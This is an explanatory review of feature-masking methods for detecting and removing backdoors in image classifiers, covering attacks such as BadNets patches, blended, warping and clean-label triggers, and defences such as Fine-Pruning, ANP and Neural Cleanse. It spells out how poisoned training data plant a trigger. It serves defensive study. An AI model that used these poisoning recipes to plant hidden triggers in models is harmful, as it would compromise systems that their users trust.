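# Feature masking for detecting backdoors in neural networks, 2018 to 2026

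## Backdoors, triggers and feature masks

A backdoor, also known as a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and can activate later with a trigger. The trigger is a pattern in the input, or a transformation of the input, that the attacker chose in advance. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, but a backdoored image classifier typically assigns images with the trigger to one wrong class that the attacker chose, called the target class.

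Feature masking is a way to look for backdoors and sometimes to disable them. A neural network classifies an image by computing layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called activations or, in most papers, features, and deriving the answer from them. If the model has a backdoor, some pixels or activations carry the trigger and others carry ordinary content, such as the shape of a road sign. A feature mask is a set of weights, usually between 0 and 1, one for each pixel or activation. Multiplying each pixel or activation by its weight keeps some and suppresses the rest. Finding suitable weights is difficult because the defender hasn't seen the trigger and usually doesn't know whether there is one.

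### How poisoned training data plant a backdoor

The standard example is a yellow sticker on a stop sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with a network that sorts U.S. traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each copied sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. Then they trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the labels, and only the yellow square distinguishes a stop sign labelled "stop" from its copy labelled "speed limit", so the network learns to use the square to tell them apart.

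The resulting model passes ordinary testing. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, yet it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a buyer with no backdoor-free model for comparison would hardly notice. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

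Someone who holds the training set has a decent chance of catching mislabelled poisoned images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by how badly each label fitted its image. The top 300 contained about 20 of the 100 poisoned images, many of them plainly mislabelled.

Much of the work on feature masking assumes post-training detection, in which the defender receives a finished model, has no access to its training data, and must decide whether it has a backdoor. The defender can run the model, read its weights and activations, and collect a few correctly labelled clean samples. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained model without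 the right to see its training data. That paper uses ten clean samples per class. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses 5% of the training set, which is 250 samples per class for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker altered. It can be very low. Yang and colleagues planted a working patch backdoor in CIFAR-10 models by altering 50 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.1%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, since a model that ignored the trigger would still assign them to that class.

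The stop-sign attack is one-to-one because the attacker wants to misclassify images of a single source class. In an all-to-one attack, the attacker wants the trigger to work on every class. A trigger trained on one source class often works on others too, and Yang and colleagues call these unintended misclassifications collateral damage.

### The attacks that recur

Researchers test their defences against a common stock of attacks. The simplest is the one from *BadNets*, a fixed patch that replaces the pixels beneath it. Write $x$ for the image, $p$ for the pattern, and $m$ for a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside. The triggered image is then

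$$x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

Blended attacks spread the trigger over the whole picture, so defenses that look for a small, compact patch are poorly suited to finding it. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a trigger $k$, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, into face photographs $x$ as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. With a small $\alpha$, a person inspecting the training data is unlikely to spot the trigger, and the attacker can raise $\alpha$ when using the backdoor. About 115 poisoned samples in a dataset of some 600,000 images were enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

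*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) replaces the shared trigger pattern with a different trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran trained a second network to generate the triggers, and trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for another image. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger succeeded 99.3% of the time, while images with a mismatched trigger were still classified correctly 88.2% of the time. Per-image triggers matter because many detectors reconstruct one candidate trigger and check that it works across a batch of clean images.

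*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a very slight warp of the image as its trigger instead of an added pattern, with the same smooth warping field for every image. In Nguyen and Tran's first attempts, the models learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, could find. They therefore added training images with other, random warps and correct labels, which forced the models to respond to the one chosen warp. Attack success was close to 100% on all four datasets. Xu and colleagues class the WaNet trigger as sample-specific, which is mostly consistent with using a fixed field because the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image.

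Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels on poisoned images. Turner and colleagues poison only images that already belong to the target class. Adding a trigger to these images isn't enough. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded 50% attack success, because a model that can recognize a bird from its appearance doesn't need the trigger to classify the image. They therefore distort each image slightly to make the bird harder to recognize, then add the trigger. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a later clean-label attack that alters 0.05% of the training set and requires only examples of the target class.

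### Splitting the network

To mask activations, the defender first has to choose a layer. Xu and colleagues write the classifier as two parts,

$$f(x) = S_b(S_a(x)),$$

and Yang and colleagues do the same. The feature extractor $S_a$, normally the convolutional layers, turns the image into a list of $d$ activations. The final classifier $S_b$ turns that list into a score for each class. A mask $m$ is another list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the defender runs $S_b$ on $S_a(x) \odot m$, or on what the mask leaves out, $S_a(x) \odot (1-m)$.

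There was some reason from the start to expect feature masking to work. When Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of their traffic-sign networks over clean and triggered images, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. To test whether these neurons mattered, they retrained the network on Swedish signs while keeping the convolutional layers fixed. The backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. Multiplying the suspicious neurons' input weights by 20 before retraining lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs by 6.6 points, so the neurons were probably slightly more active on clean images than the averages suggested. They found no filters dedicated to the backdoor in the first layer of the traffic-sign networks, but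 did find some in a simpler network for handwritten digits.

A made-up case with four activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose the image is a stop sign with the yellow square on it.

| Activation responds to | $S_a(x)$ | $m$ | $S_a(x) \odot m$ | $S_a(x) \odot (1-m)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| octagonal outline | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| red face | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| black digits | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
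| yellow square | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Let $S_b$ compute the "stop" score as the sum of the first two activations, and the "speed limit" score as the third plus twice the fourth. Without a mask, the scores are 5 for "stop" and 9 for "speed limit", so the backdoor causes a misclassification. On $S_a(x) \odot m$ they are 4.8 and 1.6, so the network correctly outputs "stop". On $S_a(x) \odot (1-m)$ they are 0.2 and 7.4, because almost all of the stop sign's features are removed and the trigger determines the output.

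The example uses a triggered image, which the defender doesn't have. The same stop sign without the sticker would give activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The fourth product would then be 0 whatever the fourth weight is, so fitting to clean images alone wouldn't show that this weight should be small. Real activations are seldom exactly zero, which makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. A defender needs a further step, such as reconstructing a possible trigger by optimization (trigger inversion), or fitting the mask to ordinary content and treating whatever remains as suspect.

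### Three questions to ask of a mask

The methods that Yang and colleagues cite as a single line of "feature masking" work from 2018 to 2024 differ more than the shared name suggests. Most of them can be classified by asking three questions.

A feature mask can apply to pixels or to activations. A pixel mask gives the trigger a location in the image, which suits a patch but makes little sense for a warp. An activation mask needs no assumption about what the trigger looks like, but it works only if the network keeps trigger and content reasonably separate at the chosen layer, and an attacker who knows this can try to mix them. Yang and colleagues use both kinds in their modified version of Neural Cleanse. They use a pixel mask to estimate where the trigger is and an activation mask to estimate the intrinsic features of a class, meaning those by which the model recognizes its genuine members.

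A mask can mark either the trigger or the ordinary content, and the notation doesn't show which. In the patch formula above, $m = 1$ marks the trigger, but in the activation mask of Xu and colleagues, a value near 1 marks ordinary content. They chose to mark ordinary content because the defender has clean samples but no examples of the trigger. This seems sensible, but the features left outside the mask then include any that the model didn't need for those clean samples, as well as the trigger's.

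Which samples does the defender fit the mask to? The answers in the literature are:

- clean samples of all classes together, which gives one global mask for the whole model (Yang and colleagues apply the word "global" more widely than this);
- samples that the defender tries to push into one candidate target class, meaning a class under test as the possible target, as Neural Cleanse does with one pixel mask per candidate;
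- samples of a pair of classes;
- samples of one class alone, which gives a class-dependent mask;
- a single input.

The choice changes the mask even in the toy example. The digits activation has a weight of 0.8 there, which could happen if the samples included speed-limit signs, because the model needs digits to recognize them. If the mask were fitted to stop signs alone, that weight should drop towards 0, because for a stop sign the digits only add to the score of the wrong class. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that the features that distinguish one class will usually not distinguish another. The choice also determines how many masks a defender has to fit. GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs that many of these papers use, has 43 classes, so the defender fits one global mask, 43 masks by class, or 1,806 masks if every ordered pair of classes needs its own.

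### Detecting a model, detecting an input, removing a backdoor

Papers in this line also address three different tasks. Detecting a backdoored model means giving one verdict on the model, ideally before anyone uses it. Yang and colleagues count the verdict on a backdoored model as correct only if the detector also names the right target class, and they run the detectors on clean models to measure false alarms. Detecting a triggered input means giving a verdict on each image, for instance while the model is in service, without changing the model. Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger stops working. Removal requires no verdict, and researchers judge it by how far the attack success rate falls and how much clean accuracy the model keeps.

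*Fine-Pruning* (2018), the earliest work that Yang and colleagues cite as feature masking, is a method for removing backdoors. It cuts neurons out of the network and then trains the rest a little further. In one traffic-sign experiment, this lowered the attacker's success rate from 99% to 29%. Nguyen and Tran, in their paper on input-aware triggers, point out that Fine-Pruning could not detect whether a model had a backdoor, and they credit Neural Cleanse as the first method that could.

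Xu and colleagues likewise restrict their defences to removing backdoors and cleaning up inputs before classification, on the grounds that detection alone does not repair a model. When Yang and colleagues later tried to compare that method with detectors, it flagged every clean model as backdoored, and they had to add a threshold to get usable results. This flaw would disqualify a detector, but it matters much less in a repair tool, since treating a clean model should only reduce its accuracy somewhat.

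## Fine-pruning, 2018: removing units that clean data leave inactive

If some units in a network serve only the backdoor, they should be mostly inactive when the trigger is absent. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg based *Fine-Pruning* on this idea. They assume that the user paid an untrustworthy company to train the model but has some clean validation data that the company never saw.

A convolutional layer outputs channels, each a grid of activations produced by one filter. Many papers call a channel a neuron. The defender runs the clean data through the model and records the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer, then removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. When accuracy falls below a preset limit, the defender stops pruning and fine-tunes the remaining network, training it a little further on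 clean data. Liu and his co-authors prune only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect.

Pruning amounts to multiplying the channels by a mask of zeros and ones. Write $a_j(x_i)$ for the activation of channel $j$ on clean sample $x_i$, and $k$ for the number of channels removed when the defender stops. Then

$$\bar a_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_j(x_i),\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar a_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ smallest}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

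In the earlier example of the stop sign, the clean image gave activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so fine-pruning first removes the channel for the yellow square, which had an activation of 0. With the mask (1, 1, 1, 0), the sign with the sticker scores 5 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", so the network classifies it correctly.

This mask is global because the average covers clean samples of all classes and the same channels are set to zero for every input. Pruning may therefore remove a channel that matters to only one class. For example, a channel with an activation of 4 on one of the 43 GTSRB classes and 0 on the rest averages below 0.1 if the classes are equally common, so it is likely to be pruned early. The accuracy check is a weak safeguard, because losing one of the 43 classes completely would lower overall accuracy by only about 2.3 points. Liu and his co-authors tested networks with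 other class counts and don't report such a loss, but the ranking method doesn't rule it out.

### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and his co-authors tried the method on three backdoored networks. The first recognized 1,283 people from photographs, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify the wearer as one chosen person. The second recognized spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. The third was a traffic-sign network with a Post-it note as the trigger, as in *BadNets*, but the attack was untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success.

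With no single target class, the attack success rate needs another definition. They used

$$1-\frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where the two $A$'s are the accuracies on triggered and on clean signs.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed channels that were active on neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and attack success fell sharply. After that, it began to damage clean accuracy. The sharp fall in attack success came only after 68% to 82% of the channels were gone, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see it happen. Stopping after clean accuracy had dropped 4 points worked reasonably well, cutting attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

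The table also covers fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent. In the "pruning-aware" rows, the attacker expects the defender to prune.

| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Digits, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
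| Digits, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

The attack success rate on traffic signs fell from 99% to 29%, which is still higher than on the other two tasks. The remaining 29% includes ordinary mistakes that the sticker makes more likely, because every misclassification of a triggered sign counts as a success for this attacker. By the formula above, accuracy on signs with a Post-it note rose from under 1% to about 62%, a large improvement but still too low to rely on in a car.

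Fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor in the face experiment, so that experiment provides little evidence about pruning. The support for combining the two steps comes from the experiments on digits and traffic signs.

### An attacker who expects pruning

The pruning-aware attacker tries to make clean and triggered inputs activate the same channels, so that no channel is used only for the trigger. Pruning alone did badly against this attacker. On faces, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. On digits, reducing attack success to 13%, as in the earlier result, lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. On traffic signs, attack success stayed high while accuracy dropped.

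Liu and his co-authors added fine-tuning because a backdoor that shares its channels with clean content survives pruning. Fine-tuning on clean data mainly changes the weights of channels that clean data activate, including the weights such a backdoor depends on. It tends to miss an ordinary backdoor, which sits in inactive channels, but pruning removes those channels. On traffic signs, the combination lowered the pruning-aware attacker's success rate from 90% to 37%.

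The explanation fits most of the table, but it doesn't predict that fine-tuning alone would remove the ordinary face backdoor. Liu and his co-authors write that fine-tuning alone works as well as fine-pruning against the pruning-aware attacker. Their figures for digits contradict this, with attack success at 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. In all six rows, fine-pruning left attack success at or below the level that fine-tuning alone reached, and it never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

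"Fine-Pruning" offered no guarantee that pruning followed by fine-tuning would remove every backdoor. It tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations. A ReLU outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so "inactive" has a clear meaning in these networks.

Fine-pruning does not determine whether a model has a backdoor. Counting the inactive channels wouldn't determine this either, because engineers who prune ordinary networks to save computation can also remove a large share of the channels without losing accuracy.

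### Masks found by optimization

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, called the activity ranking a rule of thumb and objected that it covers only one layer. Their alternative, ANP, learns a mask over the channels of all layers. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11 million weights but needs only 4,810 mask values, few enough to fit with 500 clean images.

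Wu and Wang started with an experiment in which they scaled each channel's weights and bias up or down by a limited proportion, choosing the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than a clean model under the same limit, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the right scaling can activate a backdoor channel that clean images normally leave inactive.

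The mask should therefore keep clean accuracy high even under the worst such disturbance:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss on clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the disturbances, and $\epsilon$ limits their size. The experiments used $\epsilon=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.2$, which puts most of the emphasis on the disturbed network. Afterwards, Wu and Wang set mask values below 0.2 to 0 and the rest to 1. The result is again a binary mask shared by all classes, but the method now removes channels based on how they can affect the output, and it optimizes the mask values for all channels together.

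The disturbance term is essential. When Wu and Wang fitted the mask using only the clean loss, no mask value came near 0. The stop-sign example had the same problem.

On CIFAR-10, ANP lowered attack success by an average of 96.4 points over six attacks, compared with 76.3 for fine-pruning. The two methods differed little on the simple patch trigger, where attack success was 0.5% after ANP and 5.3% after fine-pruning. Most of the gap came from the blended and input-aware triggers. On the blended trigger, attack success was still 65.4% after fine-pruning, compared with 0.5% after ANP. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate lowered attack success by 94.6 points, almost as much as ANP, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 for ANP.

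*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces RNP, which first trains the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is no better than guessing. The backdoor mostly survives because clean images don't activate it. RNP then freezes the damaged weights and learns a mask over the filters that restores clean accuracy. Filters with low mask values are suspected of carrying the backdoor, and the defender prunes them from the original, undamaged model. Against a *BadNets* patch, removing 41 neurons reduced attack success from 100% to 0.2%.

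The damaged model also tends to assign every clean image to the target class, which gives the defender a candidate for that class. Any model put through this procedure will have a most frequent class, so this result alone doesn't show that the model has a backdoor.

These methods still either keep or remove each filter, which works best if clean content and the trigger use different filters. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested for this separation by deleting filters one at a time and measuring the loss on clean and on triggered images. Some deletions raised both losses, so the network used those filters for both clean content and the trigger. The pruning-aware attacker of 2018 had set out to create this overlap, but the 2024 study found it under standard attacks, including the *BadNets* patch.

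MNP looks for filters whose weights are larger than expected from their contribution to clean accuracy, on the assumption that the excess serves the backdoor. It detects backdoored models with a separate test, not from the pruning mask. The test checks whether the usual link between a filter's size and its importance weakens after the clean behaviour is suppressed. Its detection rate was 98% across six attacks.

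### How much the learned masks improved on fine-pruning

All three papers report large gains over fine-pruning, but their results for fine-pruning itself differ widely. Each tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. After fine-pruning, the *BadNets* patch still succeeded 5% of the time in Wu and Wang's experiments, 15% in those of Li, Lyu and colleagues, and 25% in those of Li, Jiang and Yi. For an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image, the figures were 0.3%, 19% and 24%. Differences in how each team trained the backdoored models may explain some of this variation. Still, a baseline that varies so much is a poor measure of progress, particularly when the researchers running it are proposing a replacement.

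In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues tested sixteen defences against eight attacks, using three datasets, four network architectures and three poisoning rates. They later wrote that pruning methods published after fine-pruning rarely improved on it consistently.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, proposed a pruning method to improve on earlier ones, which evaluated a mask only by how the network behaves after pruning. The new method also runs the network with an inverse mask, which removes the clean components and keeps those that the backdoor uses. If the mask has separated the two correctly, the inverse-masked network should fail on clean images and still respond to the trigger.

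Splitting every channel between the two networks would leave neither of them usable, so most channels have to stay in both. For each channel, the method learns a mask value $a$ and a sharing value $s$, both between 0 and 1, and computes

$$a'=\sigma(k[a-0.5])+s\,\sigma(k[0.5-a]),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma(k[0.5-a])+s\,\sigma(k[a-0.5]),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $k=20$ makes that rise steep. With $s$ near 1, the channel stays in both networks. With $s$ near 0, it stays in one and drops out of the other, depending on whether $a$ is above or below 0.5. The inverse is thus not simply $1-m$, as it is in the method of Xu and colleagues.

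Training alternates between two steps. First, the optimizer alters clean images to stand in for triggered ones, so that the original network's prediction changes and the inverse-masked network makes the same new prediction. Then it adjusts the mask so that the pruned network classifies the altered images as it did before the alteration, while keeping its predictions on clean images.

Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 or 100 clean samples per class. The table gives the median attack success after treatment, then the median loss of clean accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. FT-SAM is a strong method that retrains the network without pruning it.

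| Method | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 12.4 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 51.4 / 0.0 | 25.2 / 0.0 | 16.7 / 0.0 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 80.6 / 0.0 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 17.3 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 4.2 / 6.5 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 19.0 | 4.8 / 3.6 | 3.3 / 0.0 |

In the 2025 tests, fine-pruning left less attack success than ANP or RNP at every sample size. RNP did much worse than the 5% average that Li, Lyu and colleagues had reported. They had warned that RNP performs poorly at poisoning rates of 1% or less and on lightweight networks such as EfficientNet. The 2025 tests include both, which probably explains part of the gap.

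The invertible masks beat fine-pruning on attack success, by a wide margin with two samples per class and by very little with ten. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss of clean accuracy relative to other pruning methods marginal, which seems inconsistent with losses of 17.3% against 3.2%. Their better argument is about recovery, which is whether the repaired network gives a triggered image its correct label rather than another wrong one. With ten samples per class, the masks' recovery fell short of the original clean accuracy by a median of 28.5%, compared with 56.1% for fine-pruning and 33.7% for FT-SAM. With 100 samples, FT-SAM was ahead on all three measures.

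The method also failed in some settings. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the *BadNets* patch still succeeded 90% of the time after treatment with ten samples per class. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have no convolutional channels to prune, so Dunnett and colleagues masked embedding dimensions instead. This worked against the patch, but input-aware triggers still succeeded about 70% of the time. When an attacker could query the repaired model and adjust the trigger to it, attack success rose above 50% in six of ten tests.

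## Neural Cleanse, 2019: one pixel mask for each candidate target class

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) set out to detect backdoors, identify the target class, reconstruct the trigger, and remove the backdoor. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images of all the other classes to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

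### Searching for the smallest trigger

The defender knows neither the mask $m$ nor the pattern $p$ in the patch formula $x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m$, so Wang and colleagues treat both as unknowns. They fix a candidate target class $t$ and solve

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\ f(x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean samples from the other classes, $f$ is the model, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is close to 0 when the model assigns the altered image a probability close to 1 of belonging to $t$. The last term, $\lVert m\rVert_1$, is the sum of the mask values. For a patch with hard edges, the sum is the number of pixels the patch covers, so a 4×4 square has size 16.

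The attacker's mask usually contains only zeros and ones, but the defender's can contain any value from zero to one. A value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern's colour with 70% of the original pixel. These intermediate values let gradient descent grow or shrink the mask gradually. With only zeros and ones, the defender would have to search through far too many sets of pixels.

Without the penalty on mask size, the optimizer could replace every image with a picture of a speed-limit sign, and the model would output "speed limit" whether or not it had a backdoor. If $\lambda$ is too large, the mask becomes too small to change the model's output. Neural Cleanse adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are classified as $t$. Every candidate class has to meet the same success rate, so the defender can compare mask sizes across classes.

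### Why the target class should need a smaller mask

Write $\delta_t$ for the size of the smallest mask that sends images of all other classes to class $t$. If the attacker's trigger $T$ works on every class, then $T$ is itself a solution to the defender's problem, and $\delta_t\le|T|$. This step is fairly safe, apart from the risk that the optimizer stops at a worse solution. But it concerns only the target class. To detect the backdoor, the defender also needs

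$$\delta_t\le|T|\ll\min_{i\ne t}\delta_i ,$$

which is an assumption about the trigger and about the clean classes.

A class targeted by a backdoor plausibly needs a smaller mask than it would without one. The small yellow square in *BadNets* is enough to turn any traffic sign into a speed-limit sign, whereas without the backdoor, a patch would have to hide much of the original sign and replace it with something like digits. Attackers also have a reason to keep triggers small, since people might notice a large one.

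The inequality can fail if the attacker uses a large trigger or if some clean class happens to be easy to reach, and researchers have found both cases.

### The outlier test

The defender still needs a rule for when a mask is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes $s_i$ from their own median:

$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\,|s_i-\operatorname{median}(s)|,\qquad \text{index}_t=\frac{|s_t-\operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}} .$$

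If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. The defender flags a class if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The defender ignores an unusually large mask, since it only means that the class is hard to reach.

Suppose a model has ten classes with mask sizes 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105, 110 and 20 (invented numbers). The median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 79, and their median is 4. The scaled MAD is therefore 1.4826 × 4 ≈ 5.93, and the last class has an index of 79 / 5.93 ≈ 13.3. The next highest index is 1.9, for the mask of size 110, so the defender flags only the last class.

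Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation because one extreme value barely changes a median. The small mask pulls the mean down to 92 and raises the standard deviation to about 25, so the mask is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

The threshold of 2 is fairly low for a test that runs once per class. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall that far below the median. A clean model with ten classes would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with the 43 classes of GTSRB would have about a 63% chance. Real mask sizes needn't be normally distributed, so the actual false alarm rate depends on the model.

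### Six backdoored models

Wang and his co-authors tested six backdoored models. They trained four of them with the *BadNets* method, altering 10% to 20% of the training images. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% to 2% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from the inventors of Trojan Attack, in which the attacker picks certain internal neurons, designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the model to link those neurons to the target class. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

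All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The method flagged the true target class in every backdoored model. It also flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube Face model, which recognizes 1,283 people, and one in the Trojan Square model. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because repairing the wrongly flagged classes as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The false flags would matter more to someone who wanted to know whom the attacker planned to impersonate, since the YouTube Face model would have 24 candidates.

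The table compares the sizes of the attacker's mask and the reconstructed mask. The last three columns give the original trigger's attack success rate, in percent, before repair and after each of two kinds of repair.

| Model | Classes | Attacker's mask | Reconstructed mask | Before repair | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 93.4 |
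| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4 | 0.1 | 95.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2 | 6.7 | 95.1 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the four *BadNets* models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and was much smaller. This is probably because retraining particular neurons also affects others, so that many patterns besides the attacker's activate the backdoor, and the optimizer finds one of the smallest. The reconstructed trigger is still good enough for detection, which needs only some small trigger for the target class.

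The experiments mostly drew clean samples from the training set, which a post-training defender doesn't have. Detection also separated all six backdoored models from the clean ones when it used half of the test set instead.

Running time is a bigger obstacle. Scanning one class of the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds on average, so scanning the whole model took 5.2 hours. For the Trojan Attack models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang and his co-authors therefore stop the search early and finish the optimization only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random classes. They use the random classes to estimate the median and the MAD. On YouTube Face, this cut the time to 1.3 hours and hardly changed the index (3.92 instead of 3.91).

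### Using the reconstructed trigger to repair the model

A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can add it to clean images and see which neurons respond, instead of guessing which neurons the backdoor uses, as in fine-pruning. Wang et al. rank neurons by how much their activation changes when the trigger is added, then remove them, starting with those that change most, until the model no longer reacts to the reconstructed trigger.

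In the *BadNets* models, Neural Cleanse had to remove at most 8% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer to bring attack success below 1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. Fine-pruning had to remove well over half before attack success fell sharply. The networks and attacks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that knowing even an approximate trigger helps a lot.

Pruning worked badly on the Trojan Square model. After 30% of the neurons were removed, the reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's own trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. The two triggers shared few of their most important neurons. A defender, who can measure only the reconstructed trigger's success rate, would think the repair had mostly worked.

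"Unlearning" retrains the model on clean images after adding the reconstructed trigger to some of them and keeping their correct labels. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the original training images (all of them for PubFig), added the trigger to a fifth of these, and trained for one pass through the data. As the table shows, attack success fell below 7% in every model. Clean accuracy fell most on GTSRB, by 3.6 points. It rose in the two Trojan Attack models, because the attack had lowered it.

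Fine-tuning on clean images alone left attack success above 93% in the *BadNets* models. This fits the explanation in *Fine-Pruning* that fine-tuning on clean data hardly changes the weights an ordinary backdoor depends on. Clean fine-tuning worked on the Trojan Attack models, so a defence that works against one kind of attack can fail against another. All these repairs used original training images. A post-training defender would have to use other clean samples instead.

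### Large triggers and several targets

Larger triggers lead to larger reconstructed masks, until the masks are about as large as those of clean classes. In the invented example, any mask larger than about 87 would escape detection. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues could detect white squares up to 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since clean classes tend to need larger masks in models with more classes.

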